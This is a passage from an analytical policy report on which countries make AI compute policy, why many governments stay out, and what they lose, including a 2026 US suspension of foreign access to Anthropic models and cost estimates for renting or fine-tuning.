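|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 299 | 41% | 66 |
| North America | 147 | 20% | 3 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 129 | 18% | 77 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 45 | 6% | 36 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 35 | 5% | 44 |
| South Asia | 26 | 4% | 24 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15 | 2% | 71 |
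| Several regions or countries | 38 | 5% | – |

The North's lead is smaller among governments than in the Igarapé figures as a whole, which include many instruments issued by companies, universities and charities, mostly in rich countries. The Global South produced 26% of the instruments that the researchers could assign to either group, but 34% of those from government bodies. Its share of each year's new instruments also rose, from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024.

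These percentages depend heavily on which countries the institute counts as "Global South". Its definition includes China (27 instruments), India (25), Singapore (24) and the UAE (8), which together supply nearly half of the Southern total. The institute's breakdown by income group doesn't reliably separate rich countries from poor ones either, because it lists only 3 instruments for all upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China with its 27.

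Only 24 of these 734 instruments are laws or binding agreements. The rest are mostly government programmes, recommendations, strategies and voluntary commitments. In January 2025 the institute knew of only three comprehensive AI laws in force, those of the EU, China and Peru. Peru's law mainly promotes AI for economic and social development, so even a binding AI law in the South need not be control policy.

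The data localisation column shows a very different pattern. Sub-Saharan Africa has the fewest AI policy instruments but the second most localisation measures. These rules concern data, but requiring bank or health records to be processed within the country also determines which data centres may do the work. Governments of countries with almost no AI chips are therefore already using territorial jurisdiction in a way that affects compute. Regional totals depend on how many countries a region has, however. Sub-Saharan Africa has nearly fifty, so its 71 measures average about one and a half per country.

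### Export controls

Export controls work only for a government with authority over something scarce. The United States restricts sales of AI chips, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines. China has limited exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which the chip industry needs. Malaysia, a middle-income country, has required a permit since July 2025 to send American AI chips on to other countries, but this rule mainly helps enforce American policy.

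New technology may further narrow the group of governments that make compute policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines proposals for chips that a controller could disable remotely or lock to one location. Such features would give a few chip-producing states, with the United States far ahead, control of critical infrastructure. The paper predicts that countries importing the chips will resist.

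### Taking part in international rules

Few countries write international AI rules, either. Citing a 2025 United Nations report, the Igarapé Institute says 118 countries, about three in five UN members, have neither proposed nor joined any international AI policy instrument. Most of them are in the Global South. By the institute's count, the Council of Europe's AI treaty had 37 signatories in November 2024, nearly all of them European.

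More countries have been taking part since then. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 includes a declaration on inclusive AI from the Paris summit in February. The declaration had 60 signatories, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. In August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state.

Those forums deal with AI in general, while forums on hardware tend to admit members by invitation. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration with a limited group of partners on supply chains for semiconductors, data infrastructure and AI hardware. The Carnegie Endowment argues for a broader coalition of democracies across the AI supply chain, which would still have conditions for membership. A delegate who reports that the country "takes part in global AI governance" should say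 in which forum, because a seat in the UN dialogue does not give the country a say in Pax Silica.

### How far the claim holds for control and for access

For control policy, the claim is still largely right. The known duties tied to compute come from the EU, South Korea and California, all of them rich. Effective export controls come from states that hold a scarce part of the supply chain, and China is the only one of these outside the Global North. Data localisation is a large exception if it counts as compute policy, so an adviser who uses the claim should say whether it does. Many of the governments without compute policy have hardly any AI chips on their soil to regulate, so they may still be interested in the subject.

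Many countries now take part in access policy. With the United States and China added to the CNAS list, about 69 countries have public AI projects, and most of them are building compute. But few countries provide most of the funding, since ten governments outside the United States and China account for about nine-tenths of the disclosed money.

The claim that compute policy is made mostly in the Global North has held up less well. The Gulf and East Asia now far exceed Europe in disclosed investment, although it is uncertain how much of that money has bought working chips. But this investment has not shifted to poor countries. Japan belongs to the Global North under the usual definition, and the UAE is richer per head than the EU average. India is the strongest example of a lower-middle-income country with a broad programme, and its lead is in the number of projects.

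The first compute projects in sub-Saharan Africa listed in the CNAS index are in Ghana and South Africa and date from the first half of 2026. According to the index, the University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative has a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million) and aims to have 300 users across at least five institutions by the third year. The initiative's public funders are the British foreign ministry and a Canadian development agency.

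## Finding out why a government has not taken part

About two-thirds of the world's countries have no project in the CNAS index of public AI, and the index does not record why. A cloud company may have judged the market too small, or the finance ministry may have refused to fund a project. The grid may fail too often, or foreign customers may not trust the courts. The government may also have compared the costs and decided to rent compute. An adviser needs to know which reason applies, because a gift of chips would help a country that lacks money but do almost nothing for one that lacks engineers.

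Most of the research explains why companies don't put chips in a country. The lack of chips explains fairly well why a government has no control policy, since it has little to regulate. It explains less well why a government has no access policy, because the government can rent chips abroad for its researchers even if a poor power grid keeps companies from putting chips in the country.

### Scale and an early start

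Alongside their 2023 census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts: five researchers, three people at hyperscalers and two in policy. They found the experts through their own professional networks, so the interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. American export controls explain why China's cloud regions had older chips, but not why Brazil's and Thailand's did. The interviews suggest two other possible explanations.

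One possible reason a country has little compute is slow diffusion. Nvidia is American and probably has its strongest distribution network at home, so new chips go to American data centres before they reach other markets. If this is the only reason, the country mostly has to wait.

The other is path dependence, in which an early lead sustains itself. The first large group of firms training big models was in the United States, so cloud companies put their best training chips there. Few customers train such models, and those who do need many chips in one place. As one expert put it, "there's no point spreading the capacity everywhere". Training can be done far from the customer, so when demand grew elsewhere it did not necessarily bring local chips. An expensive cluster must also be busy most of the time to repay its cost, which favours a few sites that many customers share. Inference is spread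 more widely because it needs to be closer to its users.

The census data fit both explanations. One of the nine regions with H100s was outside the United States and China, compared with 21 of the 48 with A100s and 45 of the 81 with V100s. Companies had spread the older chips more widely. This could be because the V100 had been available for six years, because it was the sort of chip a company would put near users for inference, or both.

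Japan, Britain and France were exceptions, since each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s. All three have a good number of AI developers, and some European customers had data they could not send abroad. Local demand can therefore attract training chips when it can't easily be met from abroad.

Since 2024, chips have reached many more places. ORF Middle East, a research institute, describes very large AI projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Brazil and Kenya. According to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, Costa Rica is trying to attract data centres with its 98% renewable grid. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, describes a $4 billion project in Armenia with 50,000 GPUs and a $15 billion commitment by Google in India. OpenAI's $25 billion complex in Argentina is still only a proposal.

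Compute has still become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the American share of new compute was still rising in the first half of 2026. Chips can spread to more countries while concentration increases because the total is growing so fast. When the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, a country can lose a fifth of its share and still end the year with twice as much compute. So events since 2024 support the diffusion account of where chips can be found, and the lasting concentration account of who has most of them. A government that waits will probably get some chips but is unlikely to close the gap.

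Few states can afford to keep up with the leading AI models, though a determined one can match earlier models fairly cheaply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, so matching last year's frontier model now takes about a third of the compute it took then. If cost is proportional to compute, this year's frontier model costs about ten times as much as a model that matches last year's.

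An official can check whether scale is the cause by asking cloud companies why they have no region in the country, or why their region there has only old chips. If the cause is slow diffusion, the companies will have a date for an upgrade. If it is scale, they will say they have too few customers there, and local developers will probably say that they train models abroad and don't much mind doing so.

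### Debt and the cost of capital

Chip buyers pay most of the cost up front, and many governments have already committed most of their money. According to Sirimanne and Tesfachew's *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year and, after these costs, has $2 billion left for everything else, including roads and vaccines. The World Bank puts the price of one Nvidia Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000. A thousand would take 1.5–2% of that $2 billion, before servers, buildings and power, and would be out of date within a few years.

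Renting avoids the up-front cost but isn't cheap either. The World Bank reports that Amazon charged $98 an hour for a machine with H100s, against $0.004 for its cheapest ordinary machine. (The chapter describes the expensive machine as having a single H100. It has eight, so the price per chip was about $12 an hour.)

In November 2026, Grigorian made the fiscal argument in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank that works on global poverty. Public debt is already high across much of the developing world, so governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies. They also often measure the full cost to the budget poorly. Grigorian recommends that they instead adopt AI by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively. In the second half of the article's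 title, Grigorian warns that these countries can't afford to sit the race out either.

Tax breaks show how a government can underestimate the cost. A ministry has to enter chip purchases in the budget, but the revenue it gives up through a tax holiday may never appear there as spending. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a tax holiday for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators that lasts until 2047. When overused, such arrangements leave the public with much of the risk and firms with much of the return, and countries may undercut one another to win the same investment. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's expects governments to face the spending and the debt risk before the gains from AI arrive.

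But debt by itself does not stop governments from taking part. Egypt, Ghana and Pakistan have all needed IMF programmes in recent years, and all three are among the ten newest countries in the CNAS index. They may have started on a small scale, or found someone else to pay.

When a government has not taken part because it lacks money, there is usually a costed plan that the finance ministry rejected, or approved but never funded. If no ministry has costed a plan, something else stopped the government earlier, even if its public debt is alarming.

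### Electricity, connections, skills and customers

The World Bank also lists more ordinary obstacles, which affect both hosting chips and renting them.

Electricity is the most obvious obstacle. The World Bank cites a 2020 International Energy Agency finding that more than 60% of developing countries face significant energy security challenges, but the figure is old and covers much more than data centres. A data centre needs a reliable supply, room on the grid and affordable power, and a country can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

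Small clusters may not strain the grid. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examined several possible clusters in Brazil and Mexico and found that all of them could run on ordinary medium-voltage industrial connections. They were also well below a 50,000-GPU ceiling discussed in debates on export controls. The more serious concerns were whether the hardware was efficient enough to keep the cost within a realistic budget and whether the grid could support larger clusters later.

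Bangladesh has not taken part, despite its government's interest. According to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the government plans to buy GPUs centrally and make data localisation mandatory, but lacks the infrastructure to do this without severe environmental damage. Of the 15 data-centre sites that the paper scored for environmental vulnerability, Dhaka's was the worst.

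Poor internet connections can keep a country from using even rented compute. A growing number of undersea cables reach Africa, but the World Bank notes that a shortage of lines running inland leaves much of their capacity unused. An official can compare the price and speed of a connection in the capital with those in a provincial university town. A large difference suggests that the country should invest in fibre before it invests in chips.

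A shortage of engineers is easy to overlook because it may look like a shortage of compute. Hyperscalers often give cloud credits, which are free computing time, to start-ups, researchers and governments. In developing countries much of this time goes unused, according to the World Bank, largely because too few people know how to set up and manage the work. People have to learn much of this on the job, and those who do often leave for better-paid work abroad. Unspent credits are about the clearest domestic sign of a skills shortage, and the universities that received them can say how many they used.

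Finally, there may be too few customers. Companies in information technology, finance and professional services use the cloud most, and an economy of farms and small shops has few of them. The number of secure internet servers per person gives a rough idea of how digital an economy is. The United States has 200 times as many per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. The government may also be holding down demand itself. Old procurement rules can stop public agencies from buying cloud services, and banks and hospitals may avoid the cloud if the law on storing data abroad is unclear.

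Demand can be estimated by comparing the GPU-hours that users need with the hours a cluster would provide. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs provides 8.76 million GPU-hours a year. If universities, ministries and start-ups would together use 900,000, the cluster would be idle about 90% of the time. The country then has a demand problem, even if all of those users are short of compute. They would need rented time, which a government can buy in small amounts.

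Countries with these obstacles can still attract investment. The IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, finds in *Data center and AI investment in emerging markets* (2026) that South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco are attracting more investment despite unreliable power and connections. According to the report, investors look for reliable electricity, fibre, land and permits, finance, and predictable rules, especially on data.

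### Why cheap power is not enough

Countries with plenty of energy often hope to use it to produce computing they can sell abroad. In July 2026, Lokshin, a World Bank economist, published a trade model of 85 countries to test whether this would work.

The model is Ricardian: countries trade because their production costs differ. A country's cost for an hour of computing depends on hardware, electricity and the data centre. Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are, and limits what each country can sell to its capacity. Buyers then compare delivered prices, which can be higher than production costs for two reasons. First, delay makes distant inference less useful, so a distant seller has to be cheaper to compete. The model applies no such penalty to training. Second, buyers add a "sovereignty premium" when they distrust the seller's country.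 The premium depends on the pair of countries, so a producer could face a high one in Germany and a low one in a neighbouring country.

Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers when buyers ignore trust, but they lose nearly all of their exports when buyers in OECD countries take their distrust into account.

The premium has such a large effect because production costs differ so little. Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost, and everyone buys it at world prices. The cheapest and dearest countries therefore differ by only 12–20%. (The gap can exceed 10% because power and buildings cost several times as much in some countries as in others.)

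The table gives a worked example for one GPU running for one hour. The 90% share and the financing penalty come from Lokshin. The total of $1.50 and the split of the other 10% are assumptions.

| Cost per GPU-hour | Large cloud company in a rich country | Local operator in a country with cheap power |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $1.35 | $1.35 |
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.03 |
| Building and other costs | $0.05 | $0.05 |
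| Subtotal | $1.50 | $1.43 |
| Extra cost of capital | – | $0.29 |
| Total | $1.50 | $1.72 |

Paying 70% less for electricity saves seven cents, or about 5%. Lokshin puts the $0.29 at roughly four times the range of electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers in the model, so the seven-cent saving is close to that range.

The $0.29 is the extra hourly cost per chip for an operator whose capital costs ten percentage points more a year than a hyperscaler's. Ten per cent of a $25,000 chip is $2,500 a year, or about 29 cents for each of the year's 8,760 hours. Each extra point therefore adds about three cents an hour, and a gap of two and a half points cancels the entire saving on power.

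Distrust can have the same effect. If a European bank would use the cheaper site only at a 5% discount, to cover the risk that a court there might not protect its data, it gains nothing by paying $1.43 there instead of $1.50 at home. Power cuts are also expensive, because the chips cost the same when they are off. If the chips run only 90% of the time, the hardware cost per useful hour rises from $1.35 to $1.50, and that $0.15 increase is twice the saving on power.

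Low costs do not necessarily attract investment. The cheapest producer in Lokshin's ranking, Kyrgyzstan, has virtually no foreign investment in data centres and only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough for about 4,000 H100s. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries but rank only in the middle on cost. Foreign hyperscalers can bring their own cheap capital to such places, which avoids the higher cost of local financing, but they then own the chips.

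The Carnegie Endowment's comparison of costs also finds that the price of power matters less than people expect, but it emphasises the speed of construction. Doubling the price of electricity would add less to an American facility's costs than a one-year delay would. That delay would move the United States from first to fifth place in the ranking, and India could rise from fifth to second by building a year faster. Delay and expensive capital are partly the same problem, because investors pay for money that is tied up in an unfinished building. A weak administration may also cause both slow permits and unreliable contracts. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), another World Bank working paper, also finds that institutions, policy and risk do much to determine which countries specialise in cloud services.

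Lokshin's result still needs some caution. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) documents that the data-centre capacities are the author's own estimates, anchored to published industry figures. The index of grid reliability combines a governance score with the author's judgement of each grid. A country with weak institutions therefore scores worse on electricity even if its power never fails, which makes it hard to separate the effect of weak institutions from that of unreliable power. The size of the sovereignty premium is also uncertain, because buyers don't publish how much extra they would pay to avoid a supplier they distrust.

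The model also explains compute exports better than public compute. A ministry that buys chips for its own universities doesn't need to attract foreign customers, such as a bank in Frankfurt, but it still faces high capital costs and power cuts.

An official can check whether investors distrust the country by looking at failed deals. If investors signed letters of intent and then asked for guarantees on power contracts, data law or arbitration abroad, distrust is probably the problem. The interest rate that banks quote a local operator directly shows the extra cost of borrowing. The official can also ask where the country's own banks keep their data. If they prefer to keep it abroad, in Frankfurt for example, foreign customers will too.

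### Staying out on purpose

A government may have considered building data centres and decided against it. One reason to do so is that compute can be bought from abroad. The World Bank calls it "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to compare local data centres with regional hubs and foreign cloud services before they promote investment. Local data centres make sense where power is stable and affordable, connections are good and domestic demand is large. Elsewhere they may be expensive and underused.

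Most of the benefit of AI may also come from using it. The World Bank finds in its *World Development Report* that adopting and adapting AI costs far less than building it from scratch. Sirimanne and Tesfachew think developing countries should deploy the frontier models that others have built. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) accepts that countries such as Cambodia, Myanmar, Sudan and Chad might put national compute aside if other industries would do more for jobs. They would still need access to shared compute through their neighbours or international organisations.

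This case against owning chips still leaves room for a policy, and even its supporters attach conditions. In the same 2026 report, the World Bank warns that countries importing AI tools must also adapt them to local languages, institutions and data, and avoid depending on a single supplier. Its 2025 report argued that the least prepared countries could start with products like ChatGPT, but that more digitally mature ones should not remain passive consumers, since the owners of the technology capture most of the gains. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws on India and the UAE to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China as a result.

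Others object to the word "abstention" because it implies that governments choose not to take part. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* treats unequal access to compute as structural power, since a few firms control chip design, chipmaking and the cloud. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* argues that the necessary upgrades often take more capital and technical capacity than governments can mobilise quickly, so they cannot sustain AI work without outside help. On this view, renting compute is hardly a choice for a government that cannot afford to buy its own. American rules on chip sales and exclusion from the forums that write AI rules may limit governments' options further.

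The two sides agree on many of the facts but disagree about what a government would do if the obstacle disappeared. The useful evidence is therefore how governments behave when conditions change.

If a government has chosen to rent compute instead of owning it, there should be evidence of renting. Trade data, though incomplete, suggest that poor countries rent very little. Their economies are small, but the data give little support to the idea that the poorest countries rent instead of owning, and many seem to do without compute.

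Government records can also help show the reason. A government that chose not to take part will usually have a comparison of costs, a budget for cloud services and perhaps a date for reviewing the decision. One that others have shut out will have records of cancelled orders, a tender that nobody bid for or a refused loan. If the files contain neither kind of evidence, the government probably hasn't considered the matter, which is a separate problem that costs little to fix.

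The strongest evidence of whether price keeps researchers from using compute is how many use it when someone else pays. The number of applicants to the University of Cape Town's donor-funded compute initiative will show how many researchers had been held back by price. Other countries can run the same test by offering a few hundred thousand dollars of cloud credits to anyone with a serious project. If researchers use up the credits in a month and ask for more, price was the obstacle. The money would do more good training engineers if most of the credits are left at the end of the year.

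## Estimating what a country loses by staying out

A government that stays out of compute policy may lose legal control over the machines that run AI for its citizens and reliable access to foreign models. It may also lose some income, research and technology in its own languages. Researchers have made rough counts of who holds that legal control. The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026 was a brief real-world test of access. The economic losses are mostly inferred, because the available figures show how many people and firms use AI but can't isolate the effect of chips.

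Any estimate also depends on what the country would have had if it had taken part. For most countries, the realistic alternative is a data centre run by a foreign cloud company, or a few hundred public GPUs. Comparing the country with the United States would make the loss look far bigger than any policy could make up.

### Control over the machines

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supplied the chips. They used the method of the 2023 Oxford census but covered nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market.

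ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives most of the counts. The nine companies had 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. On the third level, Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that American firms supply over 95% of the chips. That figure is probably a share of regions rather than of chips, since the census counts places.

| Level | What a country needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
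| Territory | AI chips in a cloud region on its soil | 33 countries (24 with chips for training, 9 with chips for inference only) |
| Ownership | A domestic company running them | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Chips | A domestic company supplying them | The United States and China |

Brazil is the only South American country on the first level, and South Africa is the only African one. Neither reaches the second, because none of the nine companies is Brazilian or South African. Peru, whose only cloud region had GPUs in 2023, is no longer on the list. Either the chips have gone or the researchers changed what they count, so the two censuses aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

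American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. ITPro puts 26 of these regions in the United States and 22 in China, which leaves 84 elsewhere. European companies run at most 6 of those 84, so American and Chinese companies run at least 78, or 93%. This share is partly due to the choice of companies, because Hawkins and colleagues left out smaller local providers, which they acknowledge may add a good deal to their home countries' compute.

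Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched more widely, looking for data centres, supercomputers and government clouds in every country except the United States. They used an AI search tool and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. For each project they recorded the operator, the company that runs the site or provides the cloud service on it. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the size of the investment serves as a proxy for computing power.

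| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American firms' share of value is 48% if they run none of the projects with unknown operators (the last row) and 84% if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75%. Chinese projects are also hard to find in public sources, so the true Chinese share is probably higher than the table shows.

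Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could reach through the law. They take 54% as the share in the United States and add 48% of the remainder, which gives 76%. The 54% comes from a count of all hyperscale data centres. Epoch AI's customs estimate, which covers only AI chips, puts 72% in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 56% of that 18%, the total is about 82%.

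This reach rests on the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Besides demanding data under the Cloud Act, the United States could order the American operator of a site in São Paulo to keep records of which AI developers use the chips, check what those developers report about their computing, or refuse service to a particular customer. China has similar laws, and its companies run sites in countries including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh.

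Such a claim doesn't guarantee control, because Brazil can give the São Paulo site conflicting orders. Which government prevails depends on each one's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and any agreement between the two states. The study therefore measures how exposed countries are to foreign law. It doesn't measure harm, which a country suffers only when a foreign government uses its claim.

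Even so, the result weakens the sovereignty argument for building data centres. A country in the Compute Desert that attracts an American hyperscaler gains only shared authority over one site, and takes on the site's demand for power, water and land. It needs a domestic operator to gain more, and Richardson and colleagues could confirm one for only 11% of the value in their data. About 12% of projects had also reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, with above-average rates in countries as different as Kenya, Pakistan, Ireland and Japan.

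Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that promise local control over data and operations. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines such services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It concludes that the services increase a country's control over its infrastructure, data and the models it runs, but often change how it depends on foreign suppliers.

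### Secure access to models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the American government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own staff, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models kept working.

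American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access for trusted partners, mainly large American firms and government agencies, and for their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government at that point to restore access for more Mythos partners, both in the US and abroad.

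Ordinary users outside the United States lost Fable 5 for 19 days, without warning, three days after its release, but they could still use an older Claude model. Few organisations can have built much on Fable 5 by then, so the direct cost was probably small, though nobody has published an estimate. Cyber defenders abroad had more reason to complain. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered those working for America's international partners. They had no claim to regain access on 26 June, when the American firms did.

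The order applied according to users' nationality, so a French user would have lost access to Fable 5 even on a server in Marseille. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that hosting compute in France may help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services. (The council describes the suspension as one for non-American users, which is what the order demanded but not what happened.) Only a model that the country already held, running on chips it could use without an American company's consent, would have been beyond the order's reach.

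The council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software or cloud hosting is unlikely, but it gives smaller precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has been unable to use American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions in 2025.

It is also unclear whether the June order was lawful. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that American export rules had treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Users of Fable 5 only exchange text with the model and never see its parameters or code, so the essay gives reasons to doubt that this counts as an export. The government could answer that users might collect enough replies to train a copy of the model, which is called distillation. A foreign ministry would be unwise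 to plan on winning this argument, since the cut-off took effect within hours.

Governments took the episode seriously. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) describes renewed debate about sovereign AI in India, Europe and elsewhere. An adviser can roughly estimate the expected loss from a cut-off before deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk. The expected yearly loss is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, multiplied by its length in days, the value of the service per day, and the share of that value lost after switching to the best alternative.

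Suppose AI tools save a health ministry $100,000 a day (these numbers are invented). If the ministry loses access to the newest model for 19 days and an older one provides 90% of the savings, it loses 19 × $100,000 × 10% = $190,000. If that happens one year in five, the expected loss is $38,000 a year, about the price of one Nvidia Blackwell chip. A year without any usable model would cost $36.5 million, and even a 1% chance of that adds $365,000 to the expected annual loss. Most of the expected loss therefore comes from the rare long cut-off, and its probability is the number people know least about.

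A minimal amount of compute, pooled between countries, also reduces the loss much more than a prestigious data centre does, and it is cheaper. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that such a pool would make the countries' dependence on foreign suppliers reversible. The argument is theoretical and nobody has tested it, but it suggests asking which services any planned cluster could keep running, and for how long, if the foreign ones stopped.

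### Firms, researchers and languages

The best-measured difference between countries is in AI use. Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North use AI tools, against 14.1% in the Global South, and that use grew nearly twice as fast in the North. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that 43% of formal firms in the United States and 23% in India say they use some form of AI, and that the gap is wider for advanced applications.

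A shortage of local chips is a poor explanation for these gaps. Most people use AI through a phone or browser, and the chips that run it can be on another continent. India hosts training chips and has more public AI projects than any other country in the CNAS index, yet its firms use AI about half as much as American ones. The World Bank blames unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy across South Asia. More GPUs would not connect the roughly 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who are offline.

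Kapur and Rosenberg's *Closing the Adoption Gap*, published by the US think tank New America in July 2026, uses interviews, surveys and case studies to examine what helps or hinders AI projects in the Global South. They conclude that a tool's fit with local circumstances matters more than its benchmark scores, and that technical fixes alone can't close the gap. Adoption gaps also tend to compound for people who are already excluded, particularly women. Scarcity has had some good effects, pushing developers towards frugal engineering, compute built up in small modules, and models that run on local devices.

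Their evidence is useful for identifying what gets in the way of a project, but it doesn't measure how much income a country loses. Research on AI that people are already building will also tend to miss projects that never started for lack of chips. Still, the evidence is consistent with other work on adoption. The Carnegie Endowment, for instance, finds that organisations hesitate to build AI into their core work when nobody is clearly responsible for it. Estimates for whole economies, such as the gains for Africa in *How to bridge the global AI divide* (Signé, 2026), are projections.

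A lack of compute plausibly holds back a country's research. A doctoral student who can't get GPU time can't run the experiment, and may choose another subject or another country. ITPro mentions talented developers leaving countries without AI compute, but gives no figures, and low pay would produce the same pattern. France has plenty of public compute by world standards, yet the French council complains that the country still struggles to keep its AI researchers because, outside a few firms such as Mistral, it offers them little work on frontier models. A modest public cluster may therefore help the researchers who stay but persuade few others to stay.

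A government with a public compute scheme could measure the effect of access for itself. If it gets more good applications than it has GPU time for, it can choose among them by lottery and, two years later, compare how many papers the winners and losers published, how many of them left the country, and how many of their models are in use. The lottery costs almost nothing, and because it is random, differences in talent or pay between the two groups should average out if enough people apply.

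One worry is that today's models mostly reflect the languages and views of a few advanced economies. CSIS's *An Open Door* says developing countries fear a new kind of colonial dependence if they can neither adapt existing models nor build their own.

Adapting a model takes little compute. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 4.8 × 10^20 operations. One H100 chip at 40% of its rated speed would finish in about 330 hours, which costs about $4,000 at $12 an hour. A model of 70 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 29,000 hours and cost $350,000. Failed attempts can multiply these costs several times, but 100 billion tokens is probably more text than most small languages have in digital form. For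 those languages, a shortage of text and of people who can prepare it is likely to limit fine-tuning before a shortage of chips does.

### Cheaper training and open-weight models

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, a country might wait. One estimate is that better algorithms halve it every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train could be matched with about 4.4 × 10^23 three years later, which a thousand H100s could do in under two weeks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the reduction at about sixfold a year, and at that rate the same cluster would need a day and a half. The country would also need engineers who know the newer methods, which leading companies don't always publish.

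A country with a fixed stock of chips can do more each year as algorithms improve, but it still falls further behind the largest developers. They benefit from the same algorithms, and the training compute of frontier models has also been growing about fivefold a year. Whether falling behind is a loss depends on what the country wants AI for. A ministry that wants medical leaflets translated gains little from better models once existing ones can do the job. The gap matters more to a software exporter, because it competes with firms that use the best models available.

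In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which take compute. A country with few chips can use the resulting methods if it learns of them, but will discover few of them itself.

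Open-weight models let a country skip most of the training. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks, and that the best American one was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. A government that keeps a recent open-weight model ready therefore has a decent substitute if it loses access to a closed one, though a weaker one for the kind of work Mythos 5 does. Nobody can withdraw a copy the government has already downloaded, but the developer may stop publishing new versions, and the French council sees growing distrust of open-weight models in Washington.

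Someone still has to supply the chips to run an open-weight model. Suppose ten million people in a hypothetical country each get 20,000 tokens a day from a large open-weight model that uses 30 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, this takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations a day. Chips often run well below their rated speed in inference, so this estimate assumes 10% of it, or 10^14 operations a second for an H100. The country then needs about 1,400 H100s running continuously, and more at busy hours. Renting 1,400 at $12 an hour each costs nearly $150 million a year.

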